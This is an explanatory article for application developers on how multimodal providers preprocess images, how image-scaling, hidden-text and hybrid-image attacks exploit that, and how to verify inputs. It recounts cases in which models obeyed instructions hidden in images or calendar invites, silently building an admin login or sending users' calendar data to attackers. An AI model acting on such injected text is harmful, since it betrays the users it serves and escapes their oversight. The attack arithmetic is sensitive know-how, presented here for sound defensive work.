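# Checking what a multimodal model actually receives: input verification and defensive design for application developers

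## What happens to an image between the upload and the model?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images, and sometimes sound or video, along with text. Most applications built on such a model depend on another company, the provider, to run it for the developer who built the application. For example, an expense tracker that reads receipts sends each picture over the internet to the provider and gets text back.

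Between the upload and the model, several programs may rotate, shrink, compress and split an image as it is converted into the numbers the model reads. Together, these changes are called preprocessing. They save computing time and standardize file formats, and they usually go unnoticed. An attacker can exploit them by building a file that looks like one thing before preprocessing and another thing after it. An application can guard against this with a pre-processing verifier, a component that checks, before the call to the provider, that what the model will receive matches what the user or the application believes it sent. How well this check works depends on where the image changes and who can inspect it there.

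### One photo, step by step

Take a phone photo of a restaurant receipt, 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, which a user uploads to the expense tracker.

| Step | Who controls it | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The user, with the phone or browser | The user and the developer |
| Decoding | The developer | The developer |
| Orientation correction | The developer, or the provider if the developer leaves it out | Whoever carried it out |
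| Resizing by the application | The developer | The developer, and the user if the application displays it |
| Re-encoding | The developer | The developer, and the user if the application displays it |
| API call | The developer | The developer and the provider |
| Resizing and padding by the provider | The provider | The provider |
| Division into patches | The provider | The provider |
| The model | The provider | The developer sees only the answer |

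The uploaded file is a JPEG, which stores the picture in compressed form. Decoding expands it into a grid of about 12 million pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. Developers usually leave this step to an image library with default settings, and two libraries can produce slightly different grids from the same file.

Phones often store a photo's pixels as the sensor read them and add a tag with the angle needed to rotate the image upright. Photo viewers apply this tag. If an application drops it without rotating the pixels, the user sees an upright receipt but the model receives a sideways one, even though no attacker has altered the image.

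The application then shrinks the photo, say to 2,048 by 1,536 pixels, to save storage and bandwidth. The scaling ratio, which is the original side length divided by the resized one, is just under 2, so each new pixel represents about four old ones. The resampling kernel is the rule that sets how much each old pixel contributes to a new one. The application then saves the resized image as a file again, a step called re-encoding, which loses a little fine detail each time with JPEG but none with PNG.

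The application then calls the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to the model. Anthropic's API for its Claude models accepts an image as encoded bytes in the request, a web address, or a reference to a stored file. If the application sends a web address, the provider fetches the image itself, after the developer's code has finished with it. Whoever runs that web server could give the developer one image and the provider another, so checking an image hosted on someone else's server proves little about what the model receives.

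Everything after the call happens on the provider's machines. Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rule for Claude. The model takes in a picture as patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one visual token. A model on the standard tier accepts at most 1,568 tokens per picture and no side longer than 1,568 pixels. The server shrinks anything larger, keeping its proportions, until it fits. The 2,048-pixel copy of the receipt would need 74 × 55 = 4,070 patches, so the server shrinks it to about 1,270 by 952 pixels, according to the function Anthropic publishes for this calculation. The server then pads the right and bottom edges up to the next multiple of 28, which gives 46 × 34 = 1,564 patches. The model turns the patches into numbers and processes them together with the text of the question. Two programs have now resized the receipt, leaving it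 with about a tenth of its original pixel count.

Anthropic's high-resolution tier allows up to 4,784 tokens and sides of up to 2,576 pixels, so the same 2,048-pixel copy goes through without resizing. Changing only the model name in a request can therefore change the image the model receives. Anthropic warns about this silent change and offers a setting that makes the server reject oversized images instead of shrinking them, but the server still pads images, converts formats and corrects orientation. The guide specifies the resized dimensions but not the resampling kernel, so a developer who leaves resizing to the server can predict the exact dimensions but only the approximate pixel values.

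### Three kinds of manipulation

An image-scaling attack hides content that appears only after preprocessing. The attacker adjusts the pixels that most affect the resized image, so that the small version shows something the full-size version does not. El lado del mal's *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, traces the technique to a paper from the 2019 USENIX conference and gives an example in which the user sees sheep but the scaled picture shows a white wolf.

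Other attackers write instructions into the picture. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it processes as if it were an instruction from the user or developer. According to TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*, this happens because AI systems cannot tell an instruction apart from the data they are supposed to work on. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in outside material, and Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* lists web content, images and documents as carriers.

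A press release from DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security, describes an attack that used an image in a public code repository. A developer pointed a model to the repository and asked it to add a basic information page to a website. The model also followed instructions in the image and built a member login with administrator credentials, without mentioning it. DeepKeep's techniques included white text on a white background, and text skewed so far that optical character recognition (OCR) software failed on it while the model could still read it. The account deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor. A person may well overlook white text on a white background, but the words are in the file at full size and don't depend on resizing to appear.

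In a third kind of manipulation, the attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts, calculated to make the model misread the image. This requires no words or second picture, and a person sees nothing odd in the image before or after preprocessing.

Checking the received input can expose the image-scaling attack, because comparing the received picture with the one the user chose reveals the wolf. Written instructions correctly pass the same check, since the model received what the application sent and the problem is the effect of the words. Someone who looks closely may still notice them, but that requires judging the picture's content, which is a separate task from checking that it arrived unchanged. The comparison doesn't catch small pixel changes, and a person usually doesn't either.

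In practice, these kinds of attack overlap. An image-scaling attack often reveals a line of text that the user couldn't see in the original image, and that text then works as a prompt injection, getting the model to act on it.

### The Trail of Bits demonstration

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits used this combination against products already in use. Its main target was Gemini CLI, Google's tool for working with its Gemini models from a command line. Gemini CLI supports tool calls, which are actions outside the conversation that a model requests, such as sending an email or reading a calendar. The model names the tool and fills in the details, and the software around the model carries out the action. Gemini CLI reaches outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. The researchers connected it to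 the MCP server of Zapier, a service that links online applications, and kept the default configuration for that server.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes an attack on a command-line AI tool. A user gives the tool a harmless-looking picture, and the system shrinks it before the model reads it. Shrinking the picture reveals text that nobody could see at full size. The user has no chance to notice because the command line has no preview. The text triggers Zapier actions that send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The Zapier configuration approves every tool call automatically, so nobody has to confirm these actions.

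The firm also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's web workbench for developers, with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's web interface
- the Gemini API, through a command-line program named llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Vertex AI Studio displayed the high-resolution original to the user, not the shrunken version that the model received. A preview like that may be worse than none, since it gives the user a reason to feel safe.

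It is hard to judge how reliable the attacks are. Trail of Bits gives no success rate for any product and describes data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI. In the abstract for a later Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the speakers go further and promise unauthorised tool execution across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. Trail of Bits also says the weakness extends "far beyond" the systems it documented. That is plausible because downscaling is so common, but the firm does not name the other systems, and SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* refers only to "likely other products".

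According to the podcast Daily Security Review, Google argued that the attack requires non-default configurations, such as automatic approval of tool calls. Trail of Bits says it used a default configuration. Both can be right, because Gemini CLI and Zapier's server have different defaults. According to Google's current documentation, *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, the "trust" setting removes all confirmations for a server and is off by default. Google advises using it only for servers "you completely control". The default configuration for Zapier's server turned it on. A user who accepted Zapier's defaults could therefore end up with automatic approval, which Google regards as non-default, for a server the user does not control.

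The later changes to Gemini CLI affect its tools and who can use it, but not the resizing. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the program does not connect to MCP servers in a folder that the user has not marked as trusted. This would have blocked the Zapier route until the user marked the folder as trusted. On 18 June 2026 Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to free, Pro and Ultra accounts, and it now directs those users to its successor, Antigravity CLI. In *An important update*, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) said the reason was that users now need several agents working together. Enterprise customers and holders of paid API keys can still use Gemini CLI. In June 2025, two months before the demonstration, Google (2025) had also described general defences for Gemini, including a notice to the user when the system blocks suspicious instructions in a file.

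### An unseen input and an unchecked action

In the calendar case, the user did not see the input that the model received, and nobody checked the action that the model requested. Trail of Bits recommends addressing the first failure with limits on upload size and a preview of what the model receives. It puts more emphasis on the second failure, and recommends requiring explicit user confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

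An unchecked action by the model can cause harm even when no image is involved. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes one such attack by researchers at the security company Miggo. They wrote instructions into the description of a calendar invitation and sent it to the target. When the target later asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini read the description, summarised the target's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. In many company calendars, the attacker could open that event. The user saw only a harmless answer. Even a perfect image check would not have stopped the attack, because the model received exactly the text that was in the invitation. TechRadar reports that Miggo has since confirmed a fix.

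An unseen input does less harm when the model has no tools, but it is still most of the problem for an application that only reads and records. Even if the expense tracker cannot send email or pay anyone, a manipulated receipt could lead it to record 900 euros where the user's photo shows 90. No confirmation dialog would appear, because the model has requested no action.

### The threat model

In this threat model, the attacker controls everything in the file, including the pixels, dimensions, format and attached data such as the orientation tag. The attacker can also study the provider's preprocessing in advance. Trail of Bits did this by running test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, through each product it tested to work out how it scaled images. It is safest to assume that the attacker also knows the application's defences. The attacker has no access to the application's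 code, the user's account or the provider's servers.

The user is honest, and may have received the file by email or found it on a website. Sometimes no user handles the file. In DeepKeep's example, the model fetched the image from a repository during routine work, so a verifier that runs only on user uploads would not have checked it.

The developer controls neither the model nor the provider's servers, so they can't retrain the model to ignore text in pictures or inspect the resized image on the server. The provider is honest, but it may change its preprocessing without the developer knowing. The developer can still decide which files to accept, exactly what to send, and how to handle the model's answer and tool calls.

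## Why can a resized image say something different from the original?

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented the picture of sheep that turns into a wolf when software shrinks it. Xiao and three co-authors had already described the idea in a 2017 preprint, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, but the 2019 paper automated it and tested it widely. The method worked against the default resizing functions of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building neural networks. It also worked against image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, although the researchers could not see how those companies resized images. They hid a picture of a sheep in 935 photos of other things. Three of the services labelled all 935 as a sheep or a goat, and Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

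The neural networks in these services classified their input correctly, because the small pictures they received did show a sheep. The deception happened earlier, in the resizing calculation. That calculation can make hidden content appear in two ways, and it can also remove visible content.

### Resizing as a weighted average

A program that shrinks a picture has to calculate each new pixel from the old ones. For a single row of pixels in one colour, the formula is

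d(p) = Σ w(pβ − u) · s(u)

Here s(u) is the brightness of pixel u in the original row, and d(p) is the brightness of pixel p in the new row. The scaling ratio is β, so pixel p in the new row corresponds to position pβ in the original row. The resampling kernel w turns the distance between that position and an original pixel into a weight. The sum runs over all the original pixels, and the weights for each new pixel add up to 1, so d(p) is a weighted average of the original brightness values.

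Common kernels give weight only to pixels within a certain distance, so each has a width:

- Nearest neighbour has a width of 1 and copies the closest pixel.
- Bilinear has a width of 2 and blends two neighbours according to how close they are.
- Bicubic has a width of 4 and follows a smooth curve that gives the outer pixels slightly negative weights.
- Area averaging takes the plain average of all the pixels that the new one replaces, so its width equals the scaling ratio.

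Suppose we shrink a row of eight pixels to a single pixel. Seven have a brightness of 200 and one is black, with a brightness of 0. Area averaging gives 175, a slightly darker grey. Nearest neighbour copies one pixel and ignores the other seven, so it gives 0 if it copies the black one.

Image libraries usually resize a picture horizontally and then vertically. The weights from the two steps multiply, so a kernel 4 pixels wide covers a 4 × 4 block of 16 pixels.

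### A few pixels can decide the result

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced image-scaling attacks to a mismatch between the kernel width σ and the scaling ratio β. The kernel moves β pixels along the original row for each new pixel. If it is narrower than β, it skips the pixels in between, and they have no influence on the result. For a square image, at most a fraction (σ/β)² of the original pixels affect the resized image.

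Suppose a program shrinks an image from 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to 512 by 512. The scaling ratio is 8, and each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. Without anti-aliasing, which widens the kernel as the ratio grows, the common methods use very different shares of the picture:

| Method | Kernel width | Pixels used out of every 64 | Pixels used in the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 262,144 |
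| Bilinear | 2 | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 16 | 4,194,304 |
| Area averaging | 8 | 64 | 16,777,216 |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, an attacker can control every pixel of the resized image by changing under 2% of the pixels in the original. Seven untouched pixels separate each changed pixel from the next, so at full size the changes look like faint grain, if they are visible at all.

Bicubic interpolation calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones, which it weights unevenly. When the new pixel falls midway between two old ones, a common version of the kernel gives the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. The four pixels in the middle of the block have a combined weight of about 1.27, and the other twelve together subtract 0.27, so an attacker can mostly concentrate on the middle four.

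This problem is called aliasing, a false pattern that appears when sampling is too coarse for the detail in a signal. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a signal needs at least two samples for each repetition of its finest pattern. At a ratio of 8, the small picture can therefore represent stripes only if each repetition spans at least 16 original pixels. If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, nearest neighbour samples the same point in each repetition and produces a solid colour. Striped shirts and brick walls cause such errors by accident. Quiring and colleagues describe the image-scaling attack as "targeted aliasing", in which the attacker arranges the error to form a chosen picture.

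In tests with a standard image classifier, Quiring and colleagues almost always produced the small image they wanted, whichever kernel or library they attacked. Making the large image look harmless was harder. They showed attack images to 36 people and asked them what they saw. With TensorFlow and OpenCV, a widely used image library, the participants missed most attack images once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. They spotted the hidden content every time when the attack targeted the bilinear and bicubic methods of Pillow, another common image library.

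The researchers also designed attacks specifically against area averaging. These attacks produced the desired small picture every time, but in most images even the version that altered the fewest pixels had to change about half of them, and the hidden content was always visible at full size. An attacker can therefore still control the result when resizing uses every pixel, but the attack is much harder to hide.

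However, a ratio of 5 is not a safety limit. The participants looked at photographs hidden in other photographs, whereas the Trail of Bits images contained hidden text. Text probably needs less room because most of the picture can stay unchanged.

The attacker can also raise the ratio by uploading a larger file. If the provider shrinks the 4,032-pixel receipt photo directly to about 1,270 pixels, the ratio is 3.2, and a bilinear kernel with a fixed width of 2 skips at least 60% of the pixels. Reducing the photo to 2,048 pixels in the application first lowers the provider's ratio to 1.6, and the same kernel then skips no pixels, but the application's own resizing step needs the same scrutiny.

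### The same name can mean different arithmetic

A developer who learns that a provider uses "bilinear" resizing still doesn't know the weights. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries, and their formulas give these results for bilinear resizing at a ratio of 8:

| Library | Place of the first sampling points | Old pixels that determine each new one |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.14 | 0, 8, 16 | 1 |
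| OpenCV 4.1 | 3.5, 11.5, 19.5 | 4 |
| Pillow 6.0 | Middle of each block | 256 |

TensorFlow's sampling points fall exactly on a pixel, so bilinear interpolation gives that pixel a weight of 1 and its neighbours a weight of 0. This turns it into nearest neighbour without any warning. OpenCV places its points midway between pixels when the ratio is 8, but it has the same weakness at odd ratios. Xiao and colleagues' sheep picture shrank from 672 by 224 pixels to 224 by 224, a ratio of 3 in one direction. With OpenCV's bilinear method, the default in Caffe, only one line of pixels in every three therefore determined the wolf in the resized image.

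Pillow widens the kernel in proportion to the ratio, to 16 pixels in this example, so each new pixel depends on a 16 × 16 block of old ones, and the blocks overlap. An attacker who changes an old pixel to influence one new pixel also affects neighbouring new pixels, and has to compensate for that elsewhere.

A single setting in a resizing library can determine whether a hidden image appears. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, combined 1,000 photos into pairs, with one photo hidden in the other, and resized them with TensorFlow. With the default settings, a classifier recognised the hidden photo in 86.6% of cases, close to its 86.9% accuracy on ordinary photos. With anti-aliasing switched on, it recognised the hidden photo in 0.3% of cases. Anti-aliasing also blurred the images slightly, which reduced accuracy on ordinary photos to 85.0%, and made resizing much slower for large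 files.

Lohn also measured the weights by lighting up one pixel at a time in a 100 by 100 image and shrinking it to 5 by 5. Without anti-aliasing, each new pixel was the average of four old ones. TensorFlow 1.14 would have used only one at that ratio, so TensorFlow had probably moved its sampling points by the time of Lohn's test. The two papers also disagree about why Pillow is resistant. Lohn's explanation is that it shrinks images in several steps, but Quiring and colleagues found the widening kernel in the code itself, which is stronger evidence.

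Two applications built on PyTorch, another framework for neural networks, could resize the same file differently. According to Lohn, PyTorch's image package, torchvision, used Pillow in 2020, but developers could also install a faster alternative that used OpenCV and was vulnerable by default.

Developers can avoid the attack by luck. In *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Johann found that an application called Husky AI resisted it because the application used Pillow. An earlier version had used OpenCV's default method, which Johann had replaced without knowing about the attack. These library versions are all several years old, so a developer should test the installed version instead of relying on the tables.

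### Coarse text under fine texture

Hidden content can also appear when the resizing is correct and no aliasing occurs. Any good resizing method keeps the broad light and dark areas of a picture and removes detail too fine for the new size. If that detail was hiding a pattern in the broad areas, the pattern becomes visible.

An image might contain large letters with an average brightness of 120 on a background with an average of 136. A checkerboard texture with squares 4 pixels wide covers both, adding 60 to one square and subtracting 60 from the next. At full size, the brightness jumps by 120 from square to square, so the difference of 16 between letters and background is hard to notice. Shrinking the image by a factor of 8 with area averaging removes the texture, because every block of 8 by 8 pixels contains equal amounts of light and dark texture, which cancel out. This leaves flat grey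 letters at 120 on a flat background at 136, faint but legible.

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns named this type of picture in *Hybrid Images* (2006). They added the coarse structure of one photograph to the fine detail of another. Someone close to the picture sees the photograph that supplied the detail. From a few metres away, they can no longer make out the detail and see the other photograph instead. Shrinking the image has much the same effect as stepping back.

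This limits how far Quiring and colleagues' result for area averaging applies. They tested attacks that make the smallest change needed to produce the desired small picture, and none of these attacks used texture to cover the change. A hybrid image doesn't depend on a few pixels, so a wider kernel offers no protection against it. A wider kernel may even help the attacker, because it removes the covering texture more cleanly.

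A masked message is easier to find in another way, because the original already contains it at a coarse scale. Blurring a picture before shrinking it leaves a masked message legible but destroys one that depends on aliasing.

Masking is a plausible attack, but there is less evidence that it works against current products than there is for aliasing. Trail of Bits listed factorized diffusion, a way of making hybrid images with an image generator, as a subject for future work.

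### Content that people see and the model never receives

Resizing can also remove details from an image that has no hidden message. When nearest neighbour shrinks an image by a factor of 8, it keeps one column of pixels and skips the next seven. A vertical line or a dot up to seven pixels wide can fall entirely within the skipped columns and disappear. If the dot is the decimal point in 90.00 on a receipt, a person reading the original sees ninety euros, but the resized image shows 9000.

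Area averaging would leave at least a grey smudge where the dot was. But shrinking by a ratio of 8 replaces 64 numbers with one, so every kernel must lose some differences between originals. With area averaging, for example, if you make one pixel in a block brighter and another darker by the same amount, the average stays the same.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, devised a test of whether a model that answers a question about an image wrongly overlooked the evidence or never received it. Their program, AliasForge, makes pairs of images that have different correct answers but are identical in every bit after preprocessing. In one example, a person counts three marks in the first image and two in the second, but the model receives the same data for both. The researchers confirm the match by comparing digital fingerprints of everything that preprocessing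 passes on.

The paper's main theorem applies when two images with different correct answers become identical after some preprocessing step and no later step goes back to the originals. Any model then has exactly the same probability of giving each answer for both images, so its average accuracy on the pair is exactly 50%, the same as guessing. A better prompt, longer reasoning or repeated attempts cannot change that, because they all work with the same data. Only new information from the original can help, such as a close-up of the relevant part.

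#### A pattern that cancels out

The construction works because the resizing functions that the researchers analysed store their weights as whole numbers. Take bicubic resizing at a ratio of 2, with a kernel that widens to eight pixels. In each direction, the weights are

(−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3) / 256

AliasForge changes four neighbouring columns in the proportions (1, −3, 3, −1). The kernel moves two pixels at a time, so it meets this pattern in five positions. Leaving out the division by 256, the effect on the new pixel is:

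| Part of the pattern under the kernel | Effect |
|---|---|
| Last two columns | −9 + 9 = 0 |
| All four, at the left end | −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| All four, in the middle | 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| All four, at the right end | 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| First two columns | −9 + 9 = 0 |

Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it easy to see. On a grey area with a brightness of 128, the four columns become 148, 68, 188 and 108. A person sees stripes in the original, but the resized area is 128 throughout. The vertical resizing step receives the same rows as it would without the pattern, so it cannot bring the stripes back. The researchers repeat the pattern in selected rows to draw visible shapes, including the digits 3 and 8.

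The pattern has to be in the right place. If it shifts by one column, the sum in one position becomes −9 − 87 + 333 − 111 = 126, and some of the striping remains.

#### When such a pair exists

Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that such patterns exist for every function that shrinks an image using whole-number weights. But a pattern is usable only if its numbers fit into an ordinary image, where brightness runs from 0 to 255. At a ratio of 2, every two columns must satisfy one equation, which leaves plenty of freedom. At 1.5, every three columns must satisfy two equations, and for bicubic resizing the largest number in any solution away from the image's edges exceeds 28 billion.

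The researchers checked 20 configurations, each a published model's bicubic resizing function at a stated input and output size. They could construct pairs for the 17 with whole-number ratios (2, 3, 4 or 6) and ruled out the three with ratios of 1.5 or 2.5. The check needs only the resizing function, not access to the model.

They then tested the pairs on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and recorded the score each model uses to make its decision. The two images had exactly the same score in all 18 scored pairs, but different scores in all 18 comparison pairs, whose patterns did not cancel out. For a third model, VisualPRM-8B, they constructed 20 pairs whose two images were identical by the time they reached the model, but a numerical fault in the model prevented them from measuring its scores.

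Such pairs are unlikely to arise by accident. None of the 200 benchmark images the researchers examined had an original size that gave a whole-number ratio. After resizing all 200 to a suitable size, they could make exact pairs from 48, and only 8 of these had clearly legible marks. An attacker can choose a suitable size, but saving the image as a JPEG can spoil the match, and the attack doesn't work on a model that accepts the image at its original size. The researchers did not test OpenCV, TensorFlow or any closed service whose preprocessing is secret.

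The three exclusions rule out only patterns that the arithmetic cancels exactly in any picture large enough to contain them. Two particular images can still become identical when the program rounds the results, and a difference that remains may be far too small for a real model to use. If a developer avoids whole-number ratios, the proof that the model can't detect the pattern no longer applies, but the model may still miss it.

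### Consequences for a defender

To limit aliasing, the resizing kernel should be at least as wide as the scaling ratio and weight the pixels fairly evenly. Developers can use Lohn's method of lighting up single pixels to check any resizing function they run themselves. Limiting upload dimensions keeps the ratio low. For applications that have to keep a narrow kernel, Quiring and colleagues offer filters that replace the pixels that determine the resized image before it is scaled.

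Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging where its slight blur does no harm. Trail of Bits advises against relying on a search for the least vulnerable resizing method. Both positions make sense because area averaging defends well against aliasing but poorly against everything else. Masked text passes through it, and at a ratio of 2 it averages the pattern (1, −1) to zero.

Masked text becomes legible in the small picture, so a person or program has to examine that version to find it. Finding missing content requires a comparison with the original, ideally by the user, who knows what was on the receipt. Asking the model to look again doesn't help if the detail never reached it. The application can send an enlarged section, but it has to choose the right one. When Cakiroglu and colleagues gave a model a higher-resolution crop from the centre of the image, its accuracy improved on only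 13 of 80 pairs and fell on 7.

Even a preview meant to show the resized image can mislead. Xiao and colleagues found that their attack also affects Firefox, Edge, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Safari, because browsers resize images to fit the page. If an application lets the browser make the thumbnail from the original file, the browser uses its own resizing kernel, which may not match the provider's.

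## How can a developer find out what the provider does to an input?

To compare what the user saw with what the model received, a developer has to know how the server resizes images. The developer can learn part of this from the provider's documentation and infer the rest by sending test images and examining the token counts and the model's answers.

### What the providers publish

Anthropic publishes the most complete resizing rule, and developers can run its resizing function themselves. Applying only the side limit gives the wrong size for a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels on the standard tier. Shrinking it to 1,568 by 882 would satisfy that limit but need 56 × 32 = 1,792 patches, and the tier allows only 1,568. The function returns 1,456 by 819, which needs 52 × 30 = 1,560 patches. One more pixel of width would start a 53rd column and exceed the patch limit. On the high-resolution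 tier, the same screenshot needs 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches and stays unchanged.

The provider may also shrink an image when both sides are within the limit. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, more than the standard tier allows, so it is reduced to 924 by 1,307 and then padded to 924 by 1,316. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude 4.7 and later models belong to the high-resolution tier and all others to the standard tier.

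That guide doesn't name the kernel either. Anthropic suggests the Pillow library in its sample code for resizing an image before upload, but that doesn't show what the server uses.

OpenAI also gives exact limits, but they depend on the model and on a setting called "detail". If the developer leaves this setting out, the API uses "auto", which has a different meaning from model to model. The 2,048 by 1,536 copy of the restaurant receipt shows the effect:

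| Model, with "auto" detail | Limits | What happens to the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65,535 pixels per side | Stays unchanged, at 3,072 patches |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,048 pixels per side and 2,500 patches | Shrinks |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,048 pixels per side and 6,144 patches | Stays unchanged |
| GPT-4o | 2,048 pixels per side, then 768 for the shorter side | Shrinks to 1,024 by 768 |

OpenAI's patches measure 32 by 32 pixels. GPT-4o uses an older system based on tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. OpenAI has no setting that prevents all resizing, but with "original" detail on GPT-6 Astra, the server shrinks only images with a side above 65,535 pixels. It rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows the resized dimensions for a given model and setting.

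Google publishes much less. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use roughly 280, 560, 1,120 (the default) or 2,240 tokens for an image, depending on a setting. Google doesn't give the pixel dimensions that correspond to these token counts. Google's *Image understanding* describes a different rule, in which the server cuts larger images into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels at 258 tokens each. For a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot, its rough formula gives six tiles, or 1,548 tokens, which doesn't match the default of 1,120. When a developer asked about the real dimensions in a Google forum thread called *Media Resolution*, a reply explained the jump from 70 to 280 tokens for video frames as a 2 × 2 arrangement of tiles. That may be right, but a forum reply isn't a reliable enough source for a security check.

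Amazon's rule leaves the shape of the resized image unclear. According to AWS's *Multimodal understanding*, the server for Nova 2 Lite chooses the closest of several standard aspect ratios. It then rescales the image until one side measures at least 896 pixels or matches the original's shorter side, whichever is larger, so a small image can grow. The receipt's ratio is 4:3, which isn't in the list that AWS's *Image understanding* gives for the first Nova models. If that list is complete, the server has to stretch, crop or pad the receipt, and Amazon doesn't explain which.

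With an open-weight model, anyone can download the model and the code that prepares its images. A configuration file for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on Hugging Face sets the resizing kernel to 3, which is Pillow's number for bicubic. It also sets a patch size of 16 pixels and merges patches in groups of 2 × 2, so each side of the image has to be a multiple of 32. The version of the resizing function in MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, also requires the total number of pixels to stay within a set range and the proportions to change as little as possible. For the newer Qwen3.5, Keras, also an open-source library, gives a range of 65,536 to 16,777,216 pixels. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 falls within that range and becomes 1,920 by 1,088, which stretches it by under 1%.

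| Model | Size rule | Kernel | Padding | Way to refuse resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | At most 1,568 patches of 28 × 28 pixels, and 1,568 pixels per side | Unpublished | Right and bottom edges, to a multiple of 28 | A setting that turns resizing into an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, "auto" detail | Original size, up to 65,535 pixels per side | Unpublished | Patches may extend past the edge, but the filling is unpublished | No setting, but an error above 30,000 patches |
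| Gemini 3 and 4 | Token budget only | Unpublished | Unpublished | None in the guides |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Closest standard proportions, with a minimum side length | Unpublished | Unpublished | None in the guide |
| Qwen3-VL | Multiples of 32, within a range of total pixels | Bicubic | None | The developer can change the code |

Even public code needs careful reading. The documentation for MaxText's Qwen3-Omni image function describes bilinear resizing, but the code uses bicubic. The function also resizes each image twice. The Qwen3-VL configuration file contains two upper limits, 16,777,216 and 1,310,720 pixels, and which one applies depends on the code that loads the file. A company that hosts an open model for others may also have changed the code, so the public version is reliable evidence of what happens to an input only when the developer runs that version.

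### Token counts as evidence of size

APIs commonly report how many tokens a request used. A developer can send the same question with and without an image and compare the difference in token counts with the published rule.

For the receipt on Claude's standard tier, the rule predicts 1,564 tokens. That count matches a grid of 46 × 34 patches, which would make the image between 1,261 and 1,288 pixels wide and between 925 and 952 pixels high. A grid of 68 × 23 would give the same count, but it doesn't match the photo's shape. The count therefore confirms only the image's approximate size.

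If the provider doesn't publish the patch size, a developer can find it by sending wider and wider images and comparing their token counts. With patches of 28 pixels, an image of 280 by 280 uses 100 tokens and one of 281 by 280 uses 110, because the extra pixel starts a new column of patches. The count then jumps every 28 pixels until the server begins to shrink the image.

Checking the token count works only if the count depends on the image's size. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini use the same tile rule, but each tile counts as 170 tokens on GPT-4o and 5,667 on GPT-4o-mini, so the count partly reflects the price. With "low" detail, both models use a fixed token count whatever the image's dimensions. Google's tile formula scales the tiles with the image, so a 960 by 540 image and a 1,920 by 1,080 image both produce six tiles.

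Developers have also found token counts that disagree with the documentation. In the forum thread *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*, one developer reported counts that did not match Google's tile rule. Another wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Documentation /docs/guides/images-vision* that OpenAI's calculator and its bills differed for GPT-5.2. OpenAI allows for a one-token difference due to rounding. A larger mismatch means the developer has misunderstood the rule or the provider isn't following it, and the developer can't tell which from the count alone.

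### Test patterns that reveal the kernel

A developer can distinguish between two kernels using test images but not token counts, because both kernels can produce images of the same size. Besides checkerboards and concentric circles, Trail of Bits used vertical and horizontal bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns, which are fine repeating lines prone to aliasing. They looked for blur, aliasing, colour errors, odd behaviour at the borders, and ringing, a faint halo beside a sharp edge. They report that this was usually enough to identify both the algorithm and the library, but they give no error rate or results for individual products.

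The weights from the previous section explain why such patterns work. Suppose a developer makes a PNG of 4,368 by 4,368 pixels. Under Anthropic's rule, the standard tier shrinks it to 1,092 by 1,092, a ratio of exactly 4. The image is black except for one white column in every four. The developer makes four versions, each with the white column in a different position. The resized images should then be plain areas with these brightness values, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white:

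| Resizing method | Brightness for the four positions |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 255 for one position, 0 for the other three |
| Bilinear without anti-aliasing | 0, 128, 128, 0 |
| Bicubic without anti-aliasing | 0, 143, 143, 0 |
| Area averaging, or bilinear or bicubic with anti-aliasing | 64, 64, 64, 64 |

The second and third rows assume that the program samples midway between two pixels, as OpenCV does at this ratio.

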